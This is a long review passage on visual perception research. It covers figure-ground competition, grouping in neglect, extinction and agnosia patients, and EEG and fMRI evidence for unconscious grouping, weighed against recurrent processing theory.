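In 2008 Peterson and Emily Skow showed such silhouettes briefly and then asked people whether a line drawing depicted a real or an invented object. People were slower when the drawing showed the kind of object the silhouette had suggested on its white side. The drawing had different borders from the silhouette, so repeated edges could not explain the effect. People were faster when the familiar object was on the black side. Peterson and Skow concluded that the brain had matched the white side to a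 stored shape and then suppressed that shape when people saw the black side as the figure.

In 2012, Peterson and colleagues tested for access to meaning by replacing the drawings with words, which people classified as naming natural or artificial things. People took 645 milliseconds when the word and the hidden object belonged to different categories and 613 milliseconds when they shared one. They took 625 milliseconds when the word named the hidden object itself, which suggests that suppression of the shape cancelled part of the benefit of a shared category.

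Natural objects tend to have curvier outlines, so a curvy border could have prepared people for a natural word without any recognition. Eight people rated the silhouettes' borders from 0 (straight) to 100 (curved), and those that suggested natural objects averaged 67, while those that suggested artificial ones averaged 37. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore showed each silhouette upright to half the participants and upside down to the rest. Each silhouette lasted 50 milliseconds, and the word appeared 133 milliseconds after the silhouette's onset.

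| Experiment | Silhouette | Delay before word | Same category | Different category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson's 2012 study | Upright | 83 ms | 613 | 645 |
| Cacciamani and colleagues, 1 | Upright | 133 ms | 625 | 680 |
| | Inverted | 133 ms | 656 | 666 |
| Cacciamani and colleagues, 2A | Upright | 166 ms | 637 | 639 |
| Cacciamani and colleagues, 2B | Upright | 250 ms | 680 | 690 |

The first row gives response times in milliseconds. The others give the same combined score that Kimchi and Peterson used.

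In the first experiment by Cacciamani and colleagues, 34 people showed a reliable advantage of 55 milliseconds with upright silhouettes and an unreliable advantage of 10 milliseconds with inverted ones. Since inversion leaves the curvature unchanged, the difference suggests recognition of the hidden object. The advantage disappeared at longer delays.

The averages make the evidence look more secure than it is. The effect of inversion was reliable only in the score that combined response times and errors, not in either measure alone. Each person had just eight trials per condition, so a single mistake would raise a combined score from 615 to 703. The comparisons that showed the effect fading at longer delays were at the threshold of significance.

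Brain responses support the main finding. In *The Ground Side of an Object*, Sanguinetti, Allen and Peterson (2014) recorded the N400, a voltage change that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a stimulus and is sensitive to its meaning. Participants classified silhouettes as real or novel objects, and each silhouette appeared twice. Repetition affected the N400 for real objects and for novel silhouettes with a familiar object on the white side, but not for novel silhouettes without one. A second experiment, in which matching words came before the silhouettes, produced the same pattern.

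Suppression also seems to reduce activity in visual cortex. Cacciamani, Scalf and Peterson, in *Neural Evidence for Competition-Mediated Suppression in the Perception of a Single Object*, scanned six people who were searching for letters in a rapid stream while silhouettes appeared off to one side. Activity in the parts of the cortex that represented the ground was lower when the ground suggested a familiar object. This happened in V4, where neurons respond to a large enough part of the image to take in the object, and in V1 and V2, where they respond to only a small part. Feedback from higher areas would explain the effect in V1 and V2. But the effect occurred only for silhouettes on the right, which a second experiment suggested had captured some attention.

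### The order of events

Peterson and her colleagues infer that the brain matches both sides of a border to stored shapes and meanings before or while it selects the figure. The word experiments alone cannot establish this order, because people would show the same benefit if the brain had chosen the black region first and processed the white one immediately afterwards. The slower responses to drawings are better evidence, because suppression makes sense if the white shape had competed with the black one to be the figure. Peterson and Gibson's experiments independently support the inference by showing that familiarity influences which side people see as the figure.

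Cacciamani and colleagues suggest two reasons why the brain would suppress the hidden object's shape but not its meaning. The two sides may compete only over which one has a shape at the border. The black shapes were also meaningless, so the hidden objects had little competition in meaning.

### A forgotten glimpse

All the behavioural evidence of unawareness comes from questions at the end of the experiment. The experimenter traced the hidden object in a sample silhouette and asked whether the participant had noticed anything similar. Cacciamani and colleagues excluded anyone who thought they might have, including four people from the first experiment. Even so, someone could have glimpsed a hidden butterfly on one trial and forgotten it by the end. As in the inattention experiments, questions after every trial would have alerted people to the hidden objects.

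Cacciamani and colleagues reply with another result from Sanguinetti's recordings. Repetition increased the P600, a later brain response linked to recognition memory, when a familiar object was on the figure side but not when it was on the ground side. If people had been noticing the ground-side objects, the P600 should have increased for those too.

Glimpses of the familiar object also don't easily explain the slower responses to drawings. People responded faster to a matching drawing when they had seen the familiar object as the figure, so a glimpse should have sped up their responses too. None of this rules out an experience that ended as soon as suppression began and left nothing to report. But the silhouettes avoid one problem with masking, because people clearly saw the black shape and its border. They missed only one interpretation of the border, so a weak visual signal is unlikely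 to explain their unawareness.

### Recognition without organisation

The brain may be able to access an object's meaning without organising the white region. Neurons high in the visual system might respond to a stretch of border that resembles a butterfly's wing and activate the category "natural" during the feedforward sweep. The effect of inversion doesn't rule this out, since neurons that have learned from upright objects could respond less to inverted ones.

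Cacciamani and colleagues favour an account in which a fast first pass processes every possible object, and they say their results provide no evidence of feedback. This fits recurrent processing theory (RPT), because Lamme allows that even fully invisible stimuli can be categorised. The word experiments are therefore better evidence for unconscious recognition than for unconscious grouping.

Recognition alone does not explain why the shape on the ground side of the border is suppressed. Suppression requires the two interpretations of the border to interact. The slower responses to drawings and the lower activity in visual cortex are therefore the more relevant evidence for unconscious organisation, although the cortical result comes from only six people.

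### How recurrence may settle the contest

Peterson and Campbell (2023), in *Backward masking implicates cortico-cortical recurrent processes in convex figure context effects*, tested whether the interaction involves recurrent processing. Their test relied on the way context changes the effect of convexity. When a display has only two regions and lasts 100 milliseconds, people see the convex one as the figure only slightly more often than chance. With eight alternating convex and concave regions, they see the convex ones as figures 85 to 90 per cent of the time, but only if the concave regions all have the same colour. Separate patches of one colour look like parts of a single background, so people see the convex regions as figures in front of it.

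If the convex regions also share a colour, they too could form a background, so the cues conflict. Most people still see the convex regions as figures and notice no conflict. Peterson and Campbell showed such displays for 100 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and asked whether a red probe lay on or off the figure. They measured the effect of context as how much more often people saw convex regions as figures in displays with eight regions than in displays with two. The effect was 3 percentage points when the mask came immediately, which was not reliably above zero, 9 points when it came after 50 milliseconds, and 16 after 100. When the convex regions had different colours, which removed the conflict, the effect was 13 points with an immediate mask and 25 after 50 milliseconds. Resolving the conflict appeared to add about 50 milliseconds.

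The feedforward sweep should reach the higher visual areas within 100 milliseconds, so Peterson and Campbell attribute the masks' effect to disrupted recurrence. Narrower displays gave the same time course, which favours feedback between areas, because signals travelling sideways within an area should take less time over shorter distances. When the display and mask went to different eyes, the extra delay for conflicting cues disappeared. Because signals from the two eyes do not combine until V1, this suggests that feedback to the thalamus helps resolve the conflict.

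The masks might instead have interrupted slow feedforward processing in higher areas. Peterson and Campbell answer that the displays with differently coloured convex regions had lower contrast, which should have delayed feedforward signals, yet they produced the context effect sooner. This makes recurrence the better explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the study recorded no brain activity and compared different groups of people.

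*Perceptual organization in computer and biological vision* (Elder, Bernhardt-Walther and colleagues, 2024), a collection that Peterson co-edited, describes recurrence as resolving the conflict before conscious perception. The experiments fit that description but do not test it, because participants reported only which region was the figure. If it is right, a simple version of RPT has a problem, because visual areas would be exchanging signals about two interpretations while the person experienced only one. A defender could say that recurrence produces experience only once it settles on an interpretation, or that people briefly experience the conflict but cannot report it. The first reply adds a condition to the theory, and the second is very hard to test.

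### An unconscious process with a conscious result

People can consciously see a figure without being aware of the process that selected it. Someone who looks at one of Peterson's silhouettes consciously sees a black shape but is unaware of the competition over its border, just as someone can suddenly remember a name without being aware of how they retrieved it.

Experiments on figure-ground assignment therefore address two questions. The silhouette experiments provide evidence that the brain can consider and reject an interpretation that the person never notices, but the person does consciously see the figure that is chosen. In Kimchi and Peterson's experiment, people could not report how the backgrounds were divided into figure and ground, so only that experiment bears on whether a completed division can be unconscious.

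Lamme claims that completed perceptual organisation marks the beginning of conscious seeing, which allows for unconscious competition over which side of a border is the figure. Evidence that a background had been divided into shapes and gaps unconsciously would contradict the claim, but Lamme could reply that Kimchi and Peterson's participants experienced the shapes without being able to report them.

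## Brain damage: grouping without awareness and awareness without grouping

Healthy volunteers usually stop missing an unexpected pattern once an experimenter asks about it. People with certain kinds of brain damage keep missing things on one side even when they are looking for them, so researchers can ask them after every trial what they saw. Other people with brain damage see the parts of an object but struggle to put them together. There is evidence that some patients group without awareness and that others are aware without grouping, though in both cases it is narrower than it first looks. Together, the two findings might suggest that grouping and awareness are independent.

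### Neglect and extinction

Neglect usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain, often in the lower part of the parietal lobe. Someone with left neglect who has to cross out every short line on a sheet of paper will typically cross out the lines on the right and leave those on the left.

Extinction is a related and often milder problem that depends on competition. A patient can see the left side, but misses what happens there when something happens on the right at the same time. For example, suppose four grey discs surround the point the patient is looking at. If a wedge briefly disappears from each of the two discs on the left, the patient correctly says "left". If wedges disappear from all four discs, the patient says only "right".

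Researchers generally regard both conditions as failures of attention, and Lamme classes neglect that way too. Early visual areas often respond almost normally to things on the neglected side, so the signal is probably stronger than under flash suppression. As with inattention, though, a patient who reports nothing on the left may have had an experience that never became available for report.

### Figures on the neglected side

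Driver, Baylis and Rafal (1992), in *Preserved figure-ground segregation and symmetry perception in visual neglect*, tested a 69-year-old man with right-hemisphere damage and severe left neglect. He saw a rectangle divided by a jagged border into a small bright region and a large dim one, and had to remember the border. Most people see the small region as the figure. The border was on the figure's right side when the small region was at the left end of the rectangle, and on its left side when the small region was at the right end.

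The man did worse when the border was further right but formed the left side of the figure. He apparently neglected the left side of a figure that his visual system had already separated from the ground. If he had simply neglected the left of the display, he should have done worse when the border was further left.

He also tended to see symmetrical regions as figures, as other people do, although he could not reliably judge whether the same regions were symmetrical. To respond to symmetry, his visual system had to compare the right half of each region with the left half, which he neglected. This result is the more informative one about awareness, although it comes from one man. In the border task he consciously saw a figure, so the result concerns the process that selected it, much as with Peterson's silhouettes.

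### Groups that bring back the missed item

Researchers can test whether grouping changes what patients with extinction report. In 1994, Robert Ward, Sarah Goodrich and Jon Driver found that patients missed the left item less often when it resembled the right one or when the two formed a familiar shape, such as an arrow. In 1996, Iain Gilchrist, Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch found that aligned edges and matching brightness each reduced extinction in a patient with damage to both parietal lobes. Both cues worked within one half of the visual field as well as across the midline, though the patient did worse when the items were slightly further apart.

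In 1997, Jason Mattingley and colleagues tested a patient known as V.R. with the four discs. When wedges disappeared from both sides, leaving notches that faced outwards, she often missed those on the left. When the notches faced inwards and formed a Kanizsa square, her extinction vanished.

The left discs lost the same amount of area in both cases, so the difference must have come from how the notches related to one another. V.R.'s visual system therefore registered that relation before she could report the left side. Once the notches grouped, she reported both sides and may well have seen the square, so the result does not show that she perceived it unconsciously. Grouping can begin before a person is aware of an item and still finish as part of a conscious experience. V.R. was also aware of the right-hand notches throughout, so the grouping could have started from them.

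### Contours, surfaces and where the grouping starts

A Kanizsa square has illusory contours and an illusory surface, and either could have helped V.R. In *Preattentive surface and contour grouping in Kanizsa figures*, Conci, Böbel and colleagues (2009) separated the two in seven patients who had had strokes 2 to 25 weeks earlier. The researchers set each patient's exposure time so that the patient would detect about 85 per cent of wedges missing only from the left. These times ranged from 25 to 1,300 milliseconds, compared with about 21 for healthy people.

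The notches were arranged in one of four ways, to produce no grouping across the midline, illusory contours along the top and bottom without a surface between them, one contour with part of a surface, or a whole square. Individual scores show that when wedges disappeared from both sides, patients detected the left ones on about 23 per cent of trials with no grouping, 54 per cent with contours, 79 per cent with a partial surface and 82 per cent with a whole square. When wedges disappeared only from the left, average detection was 72 per cent.

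Patients correctly reported wedges missing only from the right on 83 per cent of trials, so they had not simply begun to answer "both". However, each block of trials used only one arrangement, so a patient who glimpsed a large shape could have inferred, without seeing it, that the left discs had lost wedges. In that case the patient would have been aware of the shape but not of its left-hand parts, which would be closer to Persuh's results in healthy people.

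Because surfaces helped more than contours did, Conci and colleagues argue that the visual system first finds a rough surface and then uses feedback to determine its exact edges. The partial surface always came with a contour, though, so the effects of the two could have added together. They reject this explanation because illusory surfaces guide healthy people's visual search and illusory contours do not.

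In all these displays, the notches on the right always faced inwards, like the right half of a square, and only those on the left varied. Any shape could therefore have begun on the side that patients attended to and spread into the side they neglected. Conci, Groß and colleagues (2018), in *Attention as the ‘glue’ for object integration in parietal extinction*, reversed the displays so that the left notches always faced inwards, and tested 12 new patients. They also gave both versions to one of the 12, a 33-year-old woman known as Y.Z.

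The table shows how often people detected the left wedges when both sides lost wedges, as a percentage of how often they detected them when only the left side lost wedges. A score of 100 means no extinction.

| People tested | Side with fixed, inward-facing notches | No grouping | Contours | Partial surface | Whole square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 patients | Right (attended) | 31 | 74 | 117 | 120 |
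| 12 patients | Left (neglected) | 40 | 52 | 55 | 82 |
| Y.Z. | Right (attended) | 67 | 105 | 133 | 125 |
| Y.Z. | Left (neglected) | 41 to 55 | 41 to 55 | 41 to 55 | 103 |
| 12 healthy people | Left | 98 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

When the fixed notches were on the neglected side, contours and partial surfaces no longer helped reliably. Only the whole square did, and the notches in its right half also face inwards, so grouping could still have started on the attended side. Conci and colleagues conclude that attention is needed to start the grouping, which reverses what several of them concluded in 2009. They favour Pieter Roelfsema's account, in which grouping spreads step by step from an attended part and attention spreads with it.

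The 12 patients might have differed from the earlier seven in other ways, which weakens the comparison between the groups. However, the result held when the researchers kept only seven of the 12, chosen because they detected wedges missing only from the left about as poorly as the earlier group. Y.Z.'s results also support the comparison, although she did the two versions on different days, with exposures of 500 and 300 milliseconds, and saw only 16 two-sided trials of each arrangement. Loss of part of the visual field is unlikely to explain the result, because the six of the 12 patients with such a loss detected 89 per cent of wedges missing only from the left, about the same as the other six.

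Patients with milder neglect benefited more from partial surfaces that started on the left (r = 0.65). The benefit from the whole square did not correlate reliably with neglect severity (r = 0.21), as expected if the square could start on the attended side, but 12 patients are too few to show that the two correlations differ.

Leonie Nowack and colleagues found something similar with triangles that lay entirely on one side. Neglect patients detected a target in a left-hand triangle fairly well when it was the only target. When another target appeared on the right, outside the triangle, the triangle did not reduce extinction. Grouping on the neglected side could apparently attract free attention, but could not draw it away from something else.

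Extinction that disappears when items group is poor evidence that a whole shape forms automatically and then enters awareness, because in the displays with the clearest benefit, grouping could have spread from a part that the patient already saw. The visual system may still group parts on the neglected side, but too weakly for them to win the competition for attention.

### Groups that stay unreported

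Better evidence comes from experiments in which the left side influences a patient's response even though the patient does not report it. People with left neglect tend to mark the middle of a line too far to the right, so the mark indicates roughly how far to the left their visual system takes an object to extend. Vuilleumier and Landis (1998), in *Illusory contours and spatial neglect*, used this test with three patients who could not detect the left-hand discs of Kanizsa figures when judging whether two figures were the same. The patients marked the middle of illusory figures much as they did for figures with real edges, but very differently from how they did for other figures with gaps, which produced no illusory filling-in.

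If the patients had registered only the right-hand discs, their marks should have been further to the right. If they had registered the discs without linking them, the illusory figures should have produced the same marks as the other broken figures. Vuilleumier and Landis infer that grouping and filling-in can occur without explicit detection of the discs. *Explicit and implicit perception of illusory contours in unilateral spatial neglect* (Vuilleumier, Valenza and Landis, 2001) extended the approach to 12 patients with right-hemisphere damage.

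These are probably the best results for an illusory shape whose parts a person does not report. They are stronger than the results from healthy people in one respect, because the patients bisected illusory figures like real ones, whereas the priming experiments of Jimenez and Montoro found no difference between illusory figures and elements that merely grouped. However, awareness was measured in a different task, so a patient who missed the left discs when comparing two figures may have noticed them when looking for the middle of one. The bisection task also does not rule out that the patients consciously saw the illusory figure without its left discs.

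In *Perceptual grouping operates independently of attentional selection*, Shomstein, Kimchi and colleagues adapted the background-change method for eight neglect patients and ten healthy people. The chequered squares they had to compare now appeared just to the right of where they were looking. Dots on the left formed rows or columns in some blocks and a square or a cross in others.

The dots affected the patients at least as much as they affected the healthy participants. Patients were 173 milliseconds faster to say "different" when the dots' arrangement had also changed, and 121 milliseconds faster to say "same" when it had not. Healthy participants were 61 milliseconds faster in the first case and 24 milliseconds slower in the second. These averages include sessions in which the dots were on the right, and the patients took about twice as long to respond overall, which inflates differences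 measured in milliseconds. Shomstein and colleagues therefore divided each person's effect by that person's response time. With the dots on the neglected side and the chequered square unchanged, the effect averaged 5.6 per cent of response time for patients and −1.7 per cent for healthy participants.

The patients did not have to report the dots, so the experiment did not directly measure whether they saw them. A separate test partly makes up for this. Four of the patients responded to only about half of the single targets on their left, while the other four detected nearly all. If only the dots that patients noticed had influenced them, the poor detectors should have shown a smaller effect. The two groups did not differ reliably, but with four people in each, a large difference could have gone undetected. The first display also lasted about 600 milliseconds for these patients, long enough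 for attention to move to the left and back.

Shomstein and colleagues reply that the main task was too demanding to allow this, and that people with severe neglect seldom look left when there is something on the right. That makes a good case for grouping with little attention but a weaker one for grouping without awareness, because a patient who attends poorly to the left may still see something there.

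Not every patient with neglect keeps the ability to group. *Processing fragmented forms and strategic control of orienting in visual neglect*, by Humphreys, Boucart and colleagues, describes a patient with right parietal damage who was especially poor at processing fragmented forms on the left. The patient could overcome the problem by deliberately attending to the left, which suggests a difficulty in directing attention to contours. Breaking up an outline made the patient's neglect worse, so the pieces were not grouping well enough to make up for the gaps.

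### Disturbing the parietal lobe in healthy people

Strokes are large and vary from person to person, and the brain may reorganise itself afterwards. In *Right Parietal rTMS Induces Bidirectional Effects of Selective Attention upon Object Integration*, Conci, Nowack and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a brief version of the problem in 17 healthy people. They applied 40 seconds of magnetic pulses over the right intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe that helps direct attention. On other days they stimulated the motor cortex or turned the coil so that the pulses did not reach the brain. Participants then looked for missing segments in four discs, which could form a triangle on one side, a diamond across both sides or no shape.

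Grouping affected what people reported. When segments were missing on both sides, people gave the right answer on 93 per cent of trials with no shape and 94 per cent with a diamond, but only 82 to 85 per cent when a triangle on one side included one of the two targets. The triangle apparently drew attention away from the other target. The parietal stimulation had no reliable effect on these results.

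The researchers then split the participants according to whether parietal stimulation had lowered or raised their accuracy on two-sided trials, compared with motor stimulation. Seven people did worse, by 7.14 percentage points on average, and ten did better, by 7.16 points. Random variation would also produce a group that did worse and a group that did better if one sorted people this way. Across all 17 people the average change was:

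(10 × 7.16 − 7 × 7.14) ÷ 17 = 1.3 percentage points

In the seven who did worse, most of the loss was on displays with triangles, where accuracy fell from 90 to 76 per cent. Sorting people by their overall change does not guarantee that pattern, so it might be a real effect resembling extinction. But the pattern comes from seven people chosen because they did worse on these trials, and Conci and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and ask for caution. The study neither confirms nor undermines the conclusions from patients.

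### Illusory figures in blindsight

Blindsight results from damage to V1, so it is not mainly a deficit of attention. Anthony Marcel reported in 1998 that two people with blindsight could experience Kanizsa figures extending into the blind half of their visual field, although they did not see the discs there. If so, the visual system can link seen discs to unseen ones even with much of V1 missing on one side. That would be a problem for any version of recurrent processing theory (RPT) that requires feedback to the damaged part of V1, but a version based on recurrence between other visual areas might avoid this problem.

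People who are blind in half of the visual field sometimes report a complete figure when only the visible half is present. The essential comparison is therefore with displays that have no discs in the blind half, because the visible discs alone might explain the report. The people again saw the figure consciously, so the result resembles V.R.'s more than it resembles unconscious perception of a shape.

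### Seeing the parts without the whole

In 1987 Riddoch and Humphreys described a man known as H.J.A., whose stroke had damaged the back of the brain on both sides. They called his condition integrative agnosia, a difficulty combining the visible parts of an object into a whole. He could copy a drawing accurately, line by line, and still not know what it showed. When he saw a drawing of a carrot, he described a solid point and some feathery parts, and wondered whether it was a kind of brush.

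H.J.A. had particular trouble deciding which lines belonged to which object when drawings overlapped. He also recognised silhouettes better than line drawings, whereas most people find the extra detail of a drawing helpful. The lines inside an object seem to have led him to divide it in the wrong places. In visual search, most people quickly find an upside-down T among upright ones because they can group the identical upright letters and dismiss them together. H.J.A. benefited much less from this grouping.

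He was plainly conscious of what was in front of him, since he could describe it. But he hadn't lost all grouping. A "feathery part" is a cluster of lines, and copying an outline requires following a contour. Anne Giersch and colleagues later found that he could pick out a path of aligned segments among random ones about as well as other people. He also filled in edges hidden behind other shapes, which sometimes hurt his performance because he had trouble working out which shape was in front.

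The distinction between clustering and shape formation describes such cases better than "loss of grouping" does. Behrmann and Kimchi (2003) apply it to two people with agnosia, S.M. and R.N., using the term "unit formation" for clustering. Both patients could group elements into rows and columns and link aligned segments into contours, but they had difficulty giving a collection of elements an overall shape, R.N. more so than S.M. Behrmann and Kimchi also note that grouping by proximity influences performance earlier than grouping by similarity of shape.

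Clustering and the linking of aligned edges therefore tend to survive both masking and agnosia, while the grouping of separate elements into larger shapes is easily disrupted by both. The Haifa masking experiments found no priming from a large diamond of small stars that people reported not seeing, and R.N. had trouble with such shapes even in plain view. Forming a shape from separate elements probably takes more processing, and so can be disrupted in more ways. If so, the failure to find it under masking is weaker evidence about the role of awareness than it seems.

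Figure-ground assignment can also be partly disrupted. In *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences*, Brooks, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2012) tested L.G., a man who had had visual agnosia since childhood. His brain had no evident structural damage, but areas just beyond V1 functioned abnormally. Local cues at a border still influenced which side he saw as the figure, but influences from the surrounding context were disrupted. Peterson and Campbell attributed this kind of contextual influence to recurrent processing in healthy people. L.G. saw figures without this influence, which suggests that some context effects are not necessary for conscious vision. His case doesn't show that he could see without recurrent processing, since other feedback may have worked normally.

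### Seeing one thing at a time

Simultanagnosia is an inability to see more than one object at a time. It is one of the three main symptoms of Bálint's syndrome, along with trouble reaching for things by sight and trouble moving the gaze. In *The Enigma of Bálint's Syndrome*, Chechlacz and Humphreys trace the syndrome to damage to the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides of the brain.

In many displays, grouping still works in patients with simultanagnosia, even though they do not see how the objects in a scene belong together. The disorder is therefore a poor example of awareness without grouping. Humphreys and Riddoch showed two such patients a mixture of red and green circles and asked whether there were one or two colours. The patients did better when lines joined each red circle to a green one. The lines made each pair a single object, so grouping determined which colours the patients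 could see together.

Such patients have more trouble with large letters made of small letters, and often report only a small letter. Hans-Otto Karnath and colleagues tested a patient, K.B., who could name the small letters but had great difficulty naming the large one. The large letter still influenced how quickly she named the small ones, so her visual system had apparently registered some of the overall shape without her being able to report it. Her case therefore belongs with the evidence from neglect, even though she would have described what she saw much as someone with agnosia would.

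A patient who reports seeing only the parts may have failed to form the whole, or may have formed it without gaining access to it. The report alone cannot separate these possibilities, but an indirect measure such as priming or interference sometimes can.

### What the two sets of cases imply

Neuropsychologists often infer that two abilities are separate from a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost only the first ability and another has lost only the second. The apparent double dissociation between grouping and awareness in neglect and integrative agnosia is doubtful, because the evidence from the two conditions mostly concerns different kinds of grouping. In neglect, the clearest evidence of grouping that patients don't report involves rows, columns and simple illusory figures. People with integrative agnosia can often still group elements into rows and columns. They have lost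 the ability to form complex shapes, and there is little evidence that neglect patients form those without awareness.

The cases are more useful if we ask separately whether grouping is necessary for awareness and whether it is sufficient. H.J.A. was aware of the point and the leaves of a carrot without seeing a carrot-shaped whole, so not all visual experience requires forming a complete shape. Experience may still require some grouping, since each part he described had an outline or a texture that his visual system had put together, and none of these patients saw only ungrouped elements. Lamme could accept this, because he claims that perceptual organisation marks conscious seeing but does not say how much organisation is required.

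The bisection results and K.B.'s letters suggest that a grouping can influence behaviour without being available for report. So grouping is not sufficient for access. The results leave open whether it is sufficient for phenomenal consciousness, because neglect falls at the stage where Lamme thinks people experience things they cannot report. He would say that Vuilleumier and Landis's patients experienced the left side of the illusory figure. Global workspace theorists would say that they did not, but would predict the same bisection marks.

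A stricter comparison would show the same display, such as a square made of separate dots, to patients with neglect and patients with agnosia. After every trial, the neglect patients would report whether they had seen the dots and the square. If the square still influenced them on trials where they reported seeing neither, and if the agnosia patients reported the dots but showed no effect of the square, the double dissociation would then concern the same grouping.

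## Brain signals of grouping in unaware observers

Recordings of brain activity can detect a grouping even if it doesn't change what a person does, whereas priming and line bisection cannot. The faster recording methods also show when the grouping happened.

In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp measure tiny changes in voltage. The response to one picture is hard to pick out from the brain's other activity, so researchers align recordings from many presentations to the moment the picture appeared and average them into a wave called an event-related potential. If squares and random patterns produce different waves after 230 milliseconds, the brain has by then responded to some difference between them. In decoding, researchers train a program called a classifier to tell which kind of picture was shown from the pattern across all the electrodes on single trials, then test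 it on new recordings. A score above chance means the recordings contain information about which kind of picture appeared. Neither measure shows that the person experienced the difference. Both are also sensitive to any physical difference between the pictures, so the choice of control picture is crucial.

### A square that appeared 240 times

In *Visual Processing of Contour Patterns under Conditions of Inattentional Blindness*, Pitts, Martínez and Hillyard (2012) recorded EEG from people watching a 20-by-20 grid of short white lines inside a ring of eight red discs. The participants' only task was to press a key when a disc became slightly dimmer. About once a second, the lines changed direction for 300 milliseconds. In 40 per cent of these changes some of the lines formed a square, in 10 per cent they formed a diamond, and in the rest they were random.

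After ten minutes and 240 squares, participants answered a questionnaire. They first reported whether they had noticed any patterns. They then viewed six patterns, four of which had never appeared, and said how confident they were of having seen each one. Of 38 people, 20 had not noticed the square. The researchers excluded six people whose recordings were too noisy, leaving 16 unaware and 16 aware. Everyone then repeated the disc task for another ten minutes, and this time they all saw the squares.

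The table gives the average voltage for squares minus the average for random patterns, in microvolts.

| Group and stage | 220–260 ms | 300–340 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware group, before the questions | −0.64 | −0.03 |
| Aware group, before the questions | −0.54 | −0.69 |
| Initially unaware group, after the questions | −0.76 | −0.43 |
| Aware group, after the questions | −0.46 | −0.33 (just short of significance) |

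The earlier signal appeared whether or not people knew about the squares, and probably came from early visual areas. The later one appeared only when people knew about them, and probably came from the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to the shapes of objects. People whose later signal was larger also thought they had seen the squares more often. Pitts and colleagues propose that the earlier signal reflects contour integration without awareness and the later one reflects awareness.

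The design is strong because the display and the task stayed the same while people's awareness changed. The two groups also detected dim discs equally well. In a final stage, participants looked for diamonds, which made the line patterns relevant to the task. Several later signals then appeared, including a widespread one at 420 to 460 milliseconds, that had been absent when people saw the squares but did not need them for the task. Cohen and colleagues (2024) likewise note that the P3b, a late response long considered a signature of awareness, disappears in experiments where people do not have to report what they see. Late activity may therefore reflect what people do with a stimulus more than whether they see it.

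The questionnaire does not show how much the unaware group saw at the time. A few forgotten glimpses cannot explain the earlier signal, because its average was as large in the unaware group as in the aware group. If only glimpsed squares had produced it, the two groups would have needed about the same number of glimpses. Yet the unaware group rated their confidence in having seen the square at only 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for an X that had never appeared. They might still have experienced every square briefly and remembered none. The absence of the later signal is evidence against this only if that signal marks awareness, which the experiment was partly meant to establish. Pitts and colleagues acknowledge that the later signal might instead reflect a stage of binding features into objects that is necessary but not sufficient for awareness.

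The earlier signal may also not reflect a whole square. Neighbouring lines never had the same direction in the random grids, but many did in the squares. The signal could therefore reflect the brain linking neighbouring lines without combining them into an overall shape.

The signal's timing matters for recurrent processing theory (RPT). The feedforward sweep should be over well before 220 milliseconds, so the signal may depend on recurrent processing. If it does, recurrence can occur without reported awareness. Pitts and colleagues suggest that the disc task may instead have delayed feedforward processing of the lines. The signal did begin earlier when the lines became relevant, but still only at about 180 milliseconds, which favours recurrence.

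*High-density scalp EEG data acquired in an inattentional blindness paradigm* (Nobre, Nikolaev and Wagemans, 2019) provides recordings from 30 people in a very similar experiment, which other researchers can use to check these results. The early signal does not appear for every organised pattern. Shafto and Pitts (2015) found no N170, a response to faces at around 170 milliseconds, in people who had not noticed the faces they were shown. The brain may link unattended lines into a simple contour without organising them into a face.

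### Textures and illusory figures under inattention

Other experiments used brain imaging to locate the grouping more precisely. For *The influence of inattention on the neural correlates of scene segmentation* (2006), Scholte, Witteveen and colleagues showed people displays that sometimes contained regions of different texture. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In one condition, people did not know about the textured regions and failed to notice them while doing a task at the centre of their gaze. In the other, they did a similar task but perceived the regions.

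Activity in V1, V2, V3 and V4 differed between displays with and without separate regions in both conditions, as did MEG responses up to 240 milliseconds. The size of the difference did not depend on whether people noticed the regions. Attention affected only activity in area V3a and, at around 400 milliseconds, signals from MEG sensors nearer the parietal lobe. Scholte and colleagues conclude that the brain divides a scene into regions normally even when people are not attending to it. The agreement with Pitts's early signal is encouraging, but a response to the borders between textures could produce much of this result without figure-ground assignment.

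Vandenbroucke, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing without knowing*, looked for a brain signal specific to an illusory surface. People in an fMRI scanner saw a Kanizsa figure and three control figures while doing a demanding task. All four figures showed a pentagon, but only the Kanizsa figure did so without physical edges (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *When We See But Don’t See*, 2013). Participants later had to pick out the Kanizsa figure from among seven others that had not appeared. One group could not, while the other did so easily.

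Both groups showed the pattern of brain activity unique to the Kanizsa figure. A classifier trained on a person's responses to unreported Kanizsa figures could also recognise that person's responses to reported ones, and it did this better than for the control figures. This suggests that the brain represented the figure in a similar way whether or not the person could report it. The three controls also make an ordinary physical difference a less likely explanation.

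However, the identification test came after the scanning. Johannes Fahrenfort, who worked on the study, and other colleagues later pointed out that people might have had access to the figures in the scanner and forgotten them before the test. fMRI is also too slow to show whether the figure-specific activity occurred in the first few hundred milliseconds.

### Illusory surfaces in the attentional blink

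Attentional blink experiments give people less time to forget what they saw before they report it. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of pictures, they often miss the second if it comes a few tenths of a second after the first. They can answer questions about both targets at the end of each trial, a second or so later. Masking is a useful comparison because it cuts recurrent processing short, as Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme confirmed in people in 2007.

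*Perceptual integration without conscious access* (Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2017) combined the two methods. According to a 2016 preprint of the study, 11 people watched streams of red figures containing two black targets. Each target was either a Kanizsa figure or a control figure that produced no illusory surface. The second target came either 300 milliseconds after the first, which causes a blink, or at least 600 milliseconds after it, which allows recovery. Strong masks followed the second target on half the trials, and on the rest the masks were too faint to have an effect. Participants then reported whether each target had contained a surface.

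The researchers trained a classifier on EEG from a separate task, in which people watched for repeated figures and did not have to judge surfaces. It distinguished Kanizsa from control figures best at about 264 milliseconds, using mostly activity at the back of the head. Across 12 pairs of figures, its success with each pair predicted how well people detected the surface in that pair, accounting for 61 per cent of the variation. This is good evidence that the signal was related to the illusion and not to an incidental difference between the pictures.

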